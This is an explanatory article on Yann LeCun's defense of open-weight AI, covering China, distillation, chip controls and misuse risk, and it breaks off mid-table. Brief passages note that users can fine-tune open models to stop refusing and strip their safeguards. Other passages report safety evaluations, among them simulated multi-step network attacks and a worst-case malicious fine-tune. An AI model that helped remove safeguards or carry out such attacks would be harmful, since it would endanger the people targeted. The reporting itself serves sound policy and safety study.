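# Yann LeCun's defense of open-weight AI on Big Technology Podcast and in other interviews, 2024–2025

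## What LeCun said on the podcast

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist, was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from 2018 to 2025. In those years he became one of the most prominent defenders of open-weight AI, the practice of publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Critics say the practice helps criminals and rival states, especially China. LeCun addressed the concern about China in March 2025 on Big Technology Podcast, an interview show hosted by the Silicon Valley journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He said that open development moves faster than closed development and that the Chinese do not need American help. The exchange lasted four minutes, at the end of an hour on other topics, and LeCun made his fuller case for open weights elsewhere.

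LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their research on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). LeCun was the founding director of FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, from 2013 to 2017, according to Brown University's notice of the *Lemley Family Leadership Lecture* (2026). Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) that he told colleagues in November 2025 he would leave at the end of the year to found a company. He was still a Meta employee when he discussed the company's policy on the podcast.

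### Open weights, Llama and DeepSeek

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers or a partner's. Customers send text and receive replies through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The developer can log what customers send, refuse some requests, change the model suddenly or end a customer's access.

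Developers of open-weight models release the model file to the public. Users run it on their own machines and can train it further on data they choose. The developer can't see what they do with it, and can't recall the file once thousands of people have copied it. A hospital might adapt a model to medical notes, and someone else might train it to stop refusing requests.

Even if a model's weights are secret, though, developers can use its outputs alone to train another, usually weaker, model. This is called distillation.

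LeCun calls open-weight models "open source", which in software means code that anyone may read, change and share. Critics dispute this usage because someone who has a model's weights but not its training data and code can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Meta's Llama models do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, as Fortune (2024) pointed out when Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, defended the company's approach at a conference that December. Paluri called it "ridiculous" to imagine a world with "an API for intelligence".

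Llama was not very open at first. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of the first version to academics case by case and did not allow commercial use. Someone then leaked them on the message board 4chan, and VentureBeat noted that the leak put the model into the hands of developers around the world. Meta changed its policy with Llama 2, which it released free for research and commercial use on July 18, 2023, as Confino (2023) reported that day in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*. Llama 3 followed in April and July 2024, and its largest version equalled or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks, according to a history of the project in Fortune (2024). Meta wrote its own licences for all these versions. When it released a newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under the standard Apache 2.0 licence in September 2026, the programmer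 Simon Willison considered that a step up from the earlier licences, which he remembered as "janky" (Willison, 2026).

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that Kantrowitz asked about, published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and of R1, a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, in January 2025, two months before the interview. Both models performed close to the leading American ones. Their release was bound to unsettle anyone who thought of open weights as America giving its technology to China.

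### LeCun's part in Llama

LeCun says he did not build Llama, though he defended it so often that many people thought he had. In November 2025 he wrote on X that a small FAIR team in Paris built the first version and Meta's product organisation for generative AI built Llama 2, 3 and 4, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta's Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025). He said he had never worked on Llama himself but had pushed for the release of Llama 2. French Tech Journal, summarising a later interview in *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, wrote that he had "zero technical influence" on Llama.

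One account conflicts with this. Climateer Invest (2026) reposted an article, based on a Financial Times interview with LeCun, in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, picks LeCun to lead development of the company's language models and LeCun accepts on condition that they be open and free. The Decoder's account falls between the two. It says LeCun had almost nothing to do with the project after the original Llama shipped, which doesn't rule out some part in the original. LeCun's own explicit statement deserves more weight than a reposted paraphrase. But he made it seven months after the release of Llama 4, whose published benchmark results he has since described as "fudged a little bit", and by then he had good reason to distance himself from the product.

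About the decision to release, the accounts agree much better. GZERO Media takes the story back to early 2023, when ChatGPT was getting all the attention. LeCun proposed opening the first LLaMA, Meta's lawyers warned that regulators might object to a powerful system within reach of criminals and foreign adversaries, and Zuckerberg sided with LeCun. (The objections that LeCun later met in public had thus already come up inside his own company.)

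LeCun told the journalist Steven Levy how Meta decided to release Llama 2, speaking on stage at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He said Meta's leaders debated the release every week. He and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued hard for it, until Zuckerberg announced that Llama 2 would be open and asked how to do it. LeCun was recalling, some three years later, a debate his side had won, but his account fits what he wrote in 2025. It suggests that he influenced policy but had little or no influence over the engineering.

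### The record of appearances

LeCun has been Kantrowitz's guest on Big Technology Podcast three times. In December 2021, he and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman discussed how people and machines learn, in the episode *Getting AI To Think And Learn Like Humans*. He returned on January 25, 2023, for an episode that, according to its description, covered whether ChatGPT was a step toward human-level AI and, in the second half, the ethics of training models on other people's work. His third appearance was in *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* on March 19, 2025.

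LeCun did not appear on the podcast in 2024, so any remarks he made about open weights that year were made elsewhere. Meta's guest that January was Joelle Pineau, then head of FAIR, whom Fortune (2025) described as the face of the company's open approach. LeCun is not a named guest on any of the twenty episodes listed for July 10 to September 18, 2024, including the July 26 episode that discussed "Meta's Open Source Necessity". Kantrowitz's own count supports this. In March 2025 he welcomed LeCun to the show "for the third time", which matches appearances in 2021, 2023 and 2025. At the end of that episode he mentions a fourth or fifth conversation, but there he is counting back nine years. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* cites a May 2025 interview, which is probably the March one misdated, since the quoted words are the same.

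### The closing answer of March 2025

Most of the hour was about the limits of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. LeCun argued that they retrieve and recombine what people have written, that training them on more text brings diminishing returns, and that human-level AI will need a different design that learns from video how the physical world behaves. The show's description of the episode lists "the value of open source after DeepSeek" last among the topics.

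The interview had already run over time when Kantrowitz asked LeCun to say in 60 seconds what he made of DeepSeek and whether open source had overtaken the proprietary models.

"Overtaken is a strong word," LeCun said. He thought progress was faster in the open world, "that's for sure", but added that closed companies benefit from it too, because they can read what everybody else publishes. He expected open development to be faster because it draws on talent from everywhere, and no single company, however large, can come up with as many interesting ideas as the rest of the world together.

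LeCun seems to have meant that closed laboratories can be ahead while open ones gain on them. But his remark about closed companies somewhat weakens that view. If they take in every open advance and publish few of their own, they may keep their lead for as long as they can turn other people's ideas into products. A little later he went further and said that the proprietary world "may have a hard time catching up" with the innovation outside it. He offered no measurements for either statement.

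LeCun used DeepSeek as his example. He said that a small team with a lot of freedom can find ideas nobody else has had, and that if it shares them, the whole world moves forward. Only the point about sharing concerns openness, because a small team with the same freedom could be just as inventive inside a company that publishes nothing.

LeCun said Meta's partners had told him that their clients may build a prototype on a proprietary API but move to Llama or another open model when they deploy a product. He said open models cost less to run, are more secure and easier to control, and can be kept on a company's own premises. This account is second-hand and comes from firms that work with Meta, describing a choice that favours Meta's model. The reasons are still plausible, since a bank that runs a model in its own data centre doesn't have to send its documents to anyone else.

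LeCun then brought up China himself. He said some people had worried that open source would "help the Chinese or something", and that many of them had since changed their minds. "But what Deepseek has shown is that the Chinese don't need us," he said. Both published transcripts of the interview are machine-made and garble many names, but the last six words of that quotation are the same in both.

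To show how good Chinese scientists are, LeCun brought up ResNet, a 2015 paper on image recognition from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which he called the most cited paper in all of science. ResNet introduced a way to train far deeper networks than before, with dozens of layers, perhaps a hundred. Each layer copies its input to its output by default, so training has to find only the difference. A layer that receives *x* passes on *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F* is the part it learns. The first author, Kaiming He, soon joined FAIR in California, hired by LeCun, and later became a professor at MIT.

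ResNet is good evidence that first-rate research happens in China, but it is an odd example to support the claim that China does not need America, because an American company ran the laboratory and the first author then left for the United States. LeCun said that Chinese developers would manage without American releases, not that they gain nothing from them. The stronger claim would have contradicted what he had just explained, that the entire world progresses when a team shares its work. Judging how far his claim holds requires evidence about Chinese models and the chips and American weights that went into them.

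He closed by saying that Silicon Valley has no monopoly on good ideas either, and that the first Llama came from a FAIR team of twelve people in Paris. (One transcript has "the first LLM" in place of "the first Lama", but LeCun's later post about the Paris team shows he meant Llama.) He argued that science and technology advance fast when they can use the ideas and backgrounds of the whole world, and that open source makes this possible.

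LeCun uses "open source" throughout the answer to mean both published research and downloadable weights. ResNet was influential as a paper because other laboratories could read the idea and build their own networks from it. The savings for a company that deploys Llama come from having the weights. A developer could publish its methods without releasing its weights, or the reverse, so evidence for the value of one is not automatically evidence for the value of the other.

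The same blending occurs in the only other passage of the episode that touches on openness, a little past the half-hour. LeCun warned investors against any five-person startup that claims to have the secret of AGI (artificial general intelligence). He said progress would come from many ideas by researchers in many countries rather than from a single breakthrough, and that those who publish their work would outpace those who keep it to themselves. This explains much of his confidence at the end of the hour. If progress in AI is limited by ideas, the side with more researchers should win. Someone who thinks progress depends mainly on money and computing power has much less reason to expect that, and LeCun did not argue the point with Kantrowitz.

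DeepSeek had come up once before, less favorably, around the eleventh minute, when Kantrowitz described a widely shared screenshot of the model making deep-sounding remarks about human nature. He said they read like the popular history *Sapiens*, and LeCun agreed that a lot of it was "regurgitation". So LeCun admired the team's engineering but did not think its model could discover anything.

LeCun did not discuss in the hour-long episode whether open weights help people build weapons or break into computers, or whether closed models would leave a few companies in control of what everyone reads, and Kantrowitz did not ask. Both arguments are central to LeCun's case on other occasions. For example, in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the dangers of misuse overstated and said that control of information by a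 handful of companies threatens democracy.

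## Whether closing American models would hold China back

On the podcast LeCun only sketched his reply to people who fear that open weights help China. He filled it in on July 8, 2025, in a public conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) includes the transcript. Taken together, the two occasions give an argument with four premises:

1. China has excellent scientists and engineers. They would not be far behind even if the West could isolate them completely.
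2. They sometimes have ideas that nobody in the West has had. DeepSeek is LeCun's example.
3. If the West stopped publishing its ideas, they would still reach China, only later.
4. The West would slow itself down by closing, because it would lose the improvements that outsiders make.

LeCun made the first two points on both occasions and the last two only to Thompson. He concluded that closing American models would be "a bit like shooting yourself in the foot" because it would delay China somewhat, delay the West more, and make it easier for China to keep up.

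Thompson suspected that LeCun's wish for the West to lead contradicted his support for letting China study Llama and download its weights. LeCun replied that China's engineers would do well regardless, and that the lead goes to whoever turns ideas into products fastest, which he thought Silicon Valley does better than China. That resolves the contradiction, but closing models would still protect a Western lead if it delayed China more than it delayed the West. LeCun believes it would delay the West more, though he gave no figure for either delay.

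As he had on the podcast, he answered a question about weights by talking about research. A company that withholds only its weights loses the work of people who would have adapted them, but other researchers can still learn from its published methods. The fourth premise is therefore a stronger objection to keeping research secret than to withholding the weights of one powerful model.

### What DeepSeek took from Llama

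"The Chinese don't need us" combines the claim that Chinese laboratories can innovate with the claim that American weights gave them no important help. Evidence for the first does not support the second, because an inventive laboratory may also save a lot of time by using other people's work.

ResNet, the 2015 paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, is relevant only to the first claim. Nature's April 2025 analysis of citation counts ranked it first among papers published this century, which is narrower than LeCun's "all of science". Today's large language models, including Llama, use the shortcut connections that ResNet made popular, so American developers have benefited greatly from an idea that came from researchers in Beijing. No one knows how well the same researchers would have done without an American company's money and computers.

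DeepSeek is better evidence, because no American company ran it. In ChinaTalk's interview *DeepSeek*, the investor Kevin Xu said that by all estimates its team had trained entirely at Chinese universities. DeepSeek had run its own data centre since about 2019, and its engineers programmed their Nvidia chips at a level below CUDA, Nvidia's usual software, to get more work out of them. But Xu warned against generalising from DeepSeek, because a hedge fund paid for it and it had no need to earn money, while most Chinese laboratories are under commercial pressure.

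The second claim is much weaker, partly because of what LeCun himself said. When Thompson suggested that DeepSeek had used Llama, LeCun agreed that DeepSeek had learned from Llama, as it had from the whole history of AI. He added that Meta had since learned a few tricks from DeepSeek and from the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Digital Watch summarises this as saying that Llama "accelerated" AI development in China. LeCun's own words were milder, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the Chinese got nothing important from America. Xu also said that DeepSeek's researchers watched OpenAI's work and the development of Llama.

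DeepSeek's publications show that it drew on both the published research behind Llama and the model's weights. In its first paper on a language model, in January 2024, the company wrote that the detailed design largely followed Llama's. It used Llama weights a year later, when it released six small models alongside R1. DeepSeek made these by distillation, with R1 as the teacher. It took two models from the Llama family and four from Qwen and trained them further on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1's help. DeepSeek built R1 itself on its own model, V3.

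Llama's weights helped DeepSeek offer smaller versions of R1 that run on modest hardware, but nothing in these papers suggests that R1 itself depended on those weights. If Meta had kept Llama closed but published the same papers, DeepSeek could have built all six small models on Qwen. This supports LeCun's conclusion that withholding weights would deny China little, at least in DeepSeek's case. But "don't need us" is too strong, because DeepSeek began with Llama's design.

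### Military use and chip controls

LeCun's premises concern China's best laboratories, but others in China can also download open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama for military use. Six researchers from three institutions, including two under the army's Academy of Military Science, had described ChatBIT, a chatbot meant to help with intelligence and operational decisions. They built it by further training an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on military dialogues.

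Meta answered that its terms forbid such use and that the researchers had no authorisation. It called the role of a single, outdated model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, doubted the researchers had achieved much, since they had used only about 100,000 dialogue records.

Meta was probably right that ChatBIT had little military value. The case still matters to people concerned with national security, because the licence prohibited military use and the researchers ignored the ban. Meta could not see what they were doing or take the model back. A much stronger model released on the same terms would be available to the same people. And an army institute with a small budget can't necessarily train a good model just because DeepSeek can.

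The weak point in this argument is that such an institute no longer needs an American model. Since early 2025 it has been able to download DeepSeek's or Alibaba's. Withholding American weights could have slowed it in 2023, when Llama had few rivals, but would slow it much less today.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew a different lesson from DeepSeek in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), arguing that its success made American limits on chip sales more important. He wrote that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs. He argued that companies spend the savings from more efficient training on better models, which makes each chip more valuable. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, perhaps in 2026 or 2027,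 and that the controls might decide whether China could get them.

Amodei's argument is compatible with open weights. Closing weights withholds a finished model, whereas chip controls withhold the machines needed to train and run any model, including one of purely Chinese design. A single leak can defeat closed weights, as the leak of the original Llama showed, because everyone can copy the file with almost no effort, whereas smuggling a thousand chips into China makes the next thousand no easier to get. LeCun's premise that ideas will reach China anyway therefore does not apply to hardware.

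Someone can thus favour publishing American weights and also oppose selling China the best chips. LeCun and Amodei disagree about how much the chips matter. LeCun told Kantrowitz that progress comes from ideas and that training language models on more text brings diminishing returns. Amodei relies on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. Even if LeCun is right about training, a company still needs chips to serve its customers. Xu told ChinaTalk that export controls would limit what DeepSeek could build even with $100 billion.

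### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

The dispute became urgent again on July 16, 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects called it clearly the strongest open model ever released. It ranked third on the intelligence index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's cost advantage over its American rivals depends on the rival, though many reports made it sound far cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average cost of $0.94 per task for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

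K3 was further behind at breaking into computers. British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models, run with their safeguards off, averaged 28.5.

Washington's response was mostly about how Moonshot had made the model. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 and had acquired advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The German broadcaster DW reported that Washington also accused Moonshot of switching between means of access to avoid detection, and said the company had probably trained its models on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary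 Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the distillation charge but also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

It is hard to say how much distillation contributed to K3. Kratsios said the government had information but disclosed little of it. In February 2026, Anthropic had reported finding more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to Moonshot and that were made through hundreds of fake accounts. That is a lot of copying if the attribution is right, but it came months before K3 and doesn't show how much K3 relied on Fable. Lambert thought distillation explained a relatively small part of K3's strength at most, and credited Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and model design.

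Fable is a closed model, though. If the accusation is true, Moonshot got what it wanted by asking the model questions and collecting the answers, without access to the weights. LeCun could cite this as support for his view that closing models only delays the spread of ideas. It would also mean that one of China's best laboratories did find American AI worth taking.

American officials said they did not object to open weights themselves. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation and objected to covert, industrial-scale copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But the administration was reportedly also reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On July 24, four days after those reports, 25 companies and organisations published a letter against restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies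 sign open-weights letter*.

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories included Microsoft and Meta, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It argued that open weights let American firms and universities use AI cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. It also claimed benefits for cyber defence. On distillation, it asked for targeted legal measures against unlawful copying and no sweeping limits on a common technique.

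The letter does not mention China. LeCun had argued that closing American models would not hold China back, while the signatories argued mainly that restrictions would hurt America. Their argument could persuade someone who thinks LeCun is wrong about China. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of protecting its business.

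Amodei replied on July 27 in a statement on the website of Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not prevent this. The most dangerous model, he wrote, might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He proposed three other policies:

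- The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and should act against smuggling and other ways around the rules.
- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. Amodei thought this would need to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

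LeCun and Amodei disagree less about open weights than their reputations suggest, since neither thinks a ban would do much to hold China back. But Amodei's view is almost the opposite of LeCun's claim that "the Chinese don't need us". Amodei believes that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips, and that distillation can bring it to within a few months of the lead.

### The gap at the end of 2026

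The most recent estimate of the gap is from December 3, 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177.

Other measurements from 2026 give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which it has used to compare open models with closed ones and Chinese models with American ones. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking ability alone.

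| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, and closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 8 months |

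The figures differ partly because they cover different models, skills and periods. CAISI also used two tests that developers could not have seen in advance, which may be one reason its estimate of the gap is among the longest. The best Chinese open model seems to be about three months behind on general benchmarks, and probably further behind in some skills that matter to security agencies.

Raschka's two figures are the best support for LeCun's conclusion as it applies today. If Ergo is typical of American open models, a Chinese developer who downloads one gets a weaker model than Moonshot already gives away. The American models that are still ahead of China's are already closed. Withholding Llama would have hurt Chinese developers more in 2023 and 2024, when it was among the best open models.

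Losing access to American chips and the outputs of closed American models could, however, slow Chinese AI developers. On November 19, 2026, a US Commerce Department rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) described the expected damage, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expected the interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

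These are forecasts and anonymous accounts, and Moonshot's worst case may not happen. But if they are roughly right, leading Chinese laboratories depend on America for two things that closing American weights would not take away. On November 23, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. LeCun credited Chinese researchers with this kind of inventiveness, but Z.AI still wants to train the larger model, and the new chip rule may delay that model into 2027.

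## Whether open weights help people do harm

China's best laboratories can train their own models, but criminals and small terrorist groups usually can't. They depend on models that others provide, including open-weight models, which are available to everyone. LeCun and Kantrowitz did not discuss this danger on the podcast, but LeCun had addressed it in three interviews during 2024. TIME spoke to him on January 26 and published the conversation in February. Lex Fridman interviewed him in March (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The journalist Kara Swisher questioned him before an audience in Washington for On with Kara Swisher's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source* (2024), released on December 21.

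### LeCun's answers in 2024

When TIME asked why he was sure that bad actors would not misuse powerful open models, LeCun said that current models "can't invent new things". He argued that they roughly repeat their public training data, so anyone can find the same material with Google. He cited a new study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, as showing that models do not make it easier to plan a biological attack.

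He also told Fridman in March that instructions are a small part of making a weapon. He said a team of 50 experienced engineers with a precise description of how to build a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen before one worked. He argued that biological and chemical weapons likewise take practical expertise that a language model can't supply.

LeCun did not apply this argument to every future model, telling TIME that "future systems are a different story." For those, he argued that open release speeds up progress, so well-meaning people stay ahead and "the bad guys always trail behind." If someone builds a harmful AI, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He gave Fridman the same answer in March, saying that "smart AI police" would deal with rogue systems.

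TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force but would not have one in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere and that guns endanger them far more than AI does. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the police would win. If everyone can download the same model, the good side's advantage has to come from something else, such as greater numbers, more computing power or better unpublished models.

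Swisher asked in December why open models should be safer than closed ones. "Because there are more eyeballs on it," LeCun said. He said that Meta tests its models for dangerous behaviour before release and had given Llama 2 to hackers at DEF CON, a security conference, to try to do something bad with it. In almost two years of releases, he said, Meta did not know of anything really bad that anyone had done with its models.

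The remark about eyeballs comes from open-source software, where it holds up well. Programmers read the code, find a fault and publish a corrected version, which users install. Researchers can't read billions of weights this way, though they can run experiments on them that a closed developer would not allow. The larger difference is that, after researchers find a fault, a bank will install the safer version of its model, but someone who wants the unsafe version can keep it. Public scrutiny therefore helps users who want a safe model much more than it hinders people who want an unsafe one.

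LeCun's best historical example was GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear that people would flood the internet with false news. He told Swisher that he had made fun of the decision. Cornell University researchers later rated the credibility of the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and a version half its size, already public, scored 6.72, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Withholding the full model had done little to protect people. But GPT-2 could do little except write passable text, so the lack of harm from it is weak evidence that models that can write and run their own programs are safe.

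### Marginal risk and the biological evidence

LeCun's comparison with Google is a simple argument about what researchers call marginal risk. The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it, when people would still have search engines, closed models and other tools. A model can provide a lot of dangerous information and still have a marginal risk near zero if people could easily find that information elsewhere.

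His argument that the difference is close to zero has four steps:

1. A language model retrieves and recombines public text.
2. Anyone with a search engine can find that text.
3. A model therefore gives a would-be attacker no new information.
4. Turning information into a weapon takes physical skill, which a model can't provide.

The third step depends on the first, and it is incomplete even if the first is true, because a machine that only retrieves may still save a beginner weeks of searching and answer follow-up questions that a library can't.

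In the RAND study he cited, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had about a dozen small teams plan a biological attack over up to seven weeks, with each person working at most 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model from 2023. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. LeCun told TIME that models don't help, which is a stronger claim than the study's finding. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the researchers warned that later models might do better.

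In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial it had run on its own closed model, Claude Opus 4. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out a serious risk, so it added stricter safeguards.

The fourth step has held up better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The tasks together resembled the steps needed to produce a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference well within chance. The model group did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks. The best estimate was that models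 made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. So laboratory work was still hard for beginners in the summer of 2025, much as LeCun had told Fridman. The trial did not measure how much models help trained biologists, who might be more dangerous users.

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) is the closest test of the marginal risk of open weights. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. The copy was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 but slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

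That was a reasonable use of marginal risk, but the method has a flaw when developers apply it repeatedly, because each release raises *R*₀ for the next. A dozen releases, each barely stronger than the last, could all pass and together add a great deal of risk. The biological results also come from models of 2025 or earlier, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

### Whether models can solve new problems

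The first step of LeCun's argument follows from his general view of language models, which he also gave Kantrowitz. He told Fridman that such a model "doesn't think about its answer really. It retrieves it". In April 2026 he still held that these systems "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

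Two months later, in an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he made an important exception for coding and mathematics. He said language models work very well there because manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning". Gamble was a friendly interviewer, since his investment firm has a stake in AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after Meta. LeCun thought language models would never manage everyday tasks that need common sense and planning. He also gave a test of intelligence, the ability to "solve new problems you've not been trained to solve".

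By that test, language models had done something intelligent in mathematics by November 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Claude could not have retrieved the proof from its training data, because nobody had found one before. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which computers check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

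The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He thought current AI could not have done it alone (Marcus, 2026, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). His point fairly qualifies the achievement, but it offers little reassurance about misuse, because a malicious expert can guide a model too.

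LeCun's exception matters most for hacking, which consists largely of finding faults in code and writing code to exploit them. If models can reason about code, they may find faults that no one has published and that a search engine therefore could not turn up. His premise still gives some support to his view of biological weapons, where much of the work is physical, but hardly any to his view of computer attacks. LeCun did not draw this conclusion. French Tech Journal reported that at VivaTech in the same month he described language models as a way of disseminating knowledge rather than generating it.

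### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, fear misuse of open weights for reasons that don't depend on how models reason. In a post on X in October 2023, Hinton mocked the idea that good AI will beat bad AI by sarcastically proposing to open-source nuclear weapons too, since the good guys would always have bigger ones. In interviews he has compared a trained model's weights to fissile material, the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to get. Most people can't afford to train a large model, but adapting a finished one costs little, so a company that publishes weights removes that barrier.

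The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio and written by a large group of experts, says that developers can't recall open weights or monitor their use, and that users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily than a closed one's. It also says that open weights have large benefits for research and for people with few resources.

Amodei had made much the same case to the US Senate on July 25, 2023. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his testimony that after an uncontrolled release, "It's entirely out of your hands". Even the defenders of open weights who signed Nvidia's July 2026 letter against restrictions accept this, writing that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

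LeCun told Swisher that Bengio worries mainly about bad people using AI for things like biological weapons, and that people had "incredibly inflated" such dangers. This argument about the likelihood of harm doesn't address what a developer could do after releasing a model that turned out to be dangerous. LeCun suggested to Fridman that future open systems could have basic guardrails built into their objectives. But a user who has the weights and the code can change those objectives, so the guardrails would mainly restrain people who choose to keep them.

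Closed models also have weaknesses. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot's fake accounts, a developer's monitoring can miss a lot. The safety gap between open and closed models may also narrow. Anthropic's July 2026 statement mentions research with the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts, which Amodei thinks may make open weights safer.

### How much time closed weights can buy

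Cyberattacks are the best test of the value of keeping weights closed, because government testers have given open and closed models the same exercise, the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 also attempted. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the exercise and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the exercise, on April 7, 2026. It finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

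Suppose Anthropic had published the weights that day. Attackers would have had the model at once. By keeping it closed, the company delayed them until someone else released an open model of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put that delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Adding the different estimates of the gap to April 7 gives these dates:

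| Assumed gap | Basis | Open model catches up |
|---|---|---|
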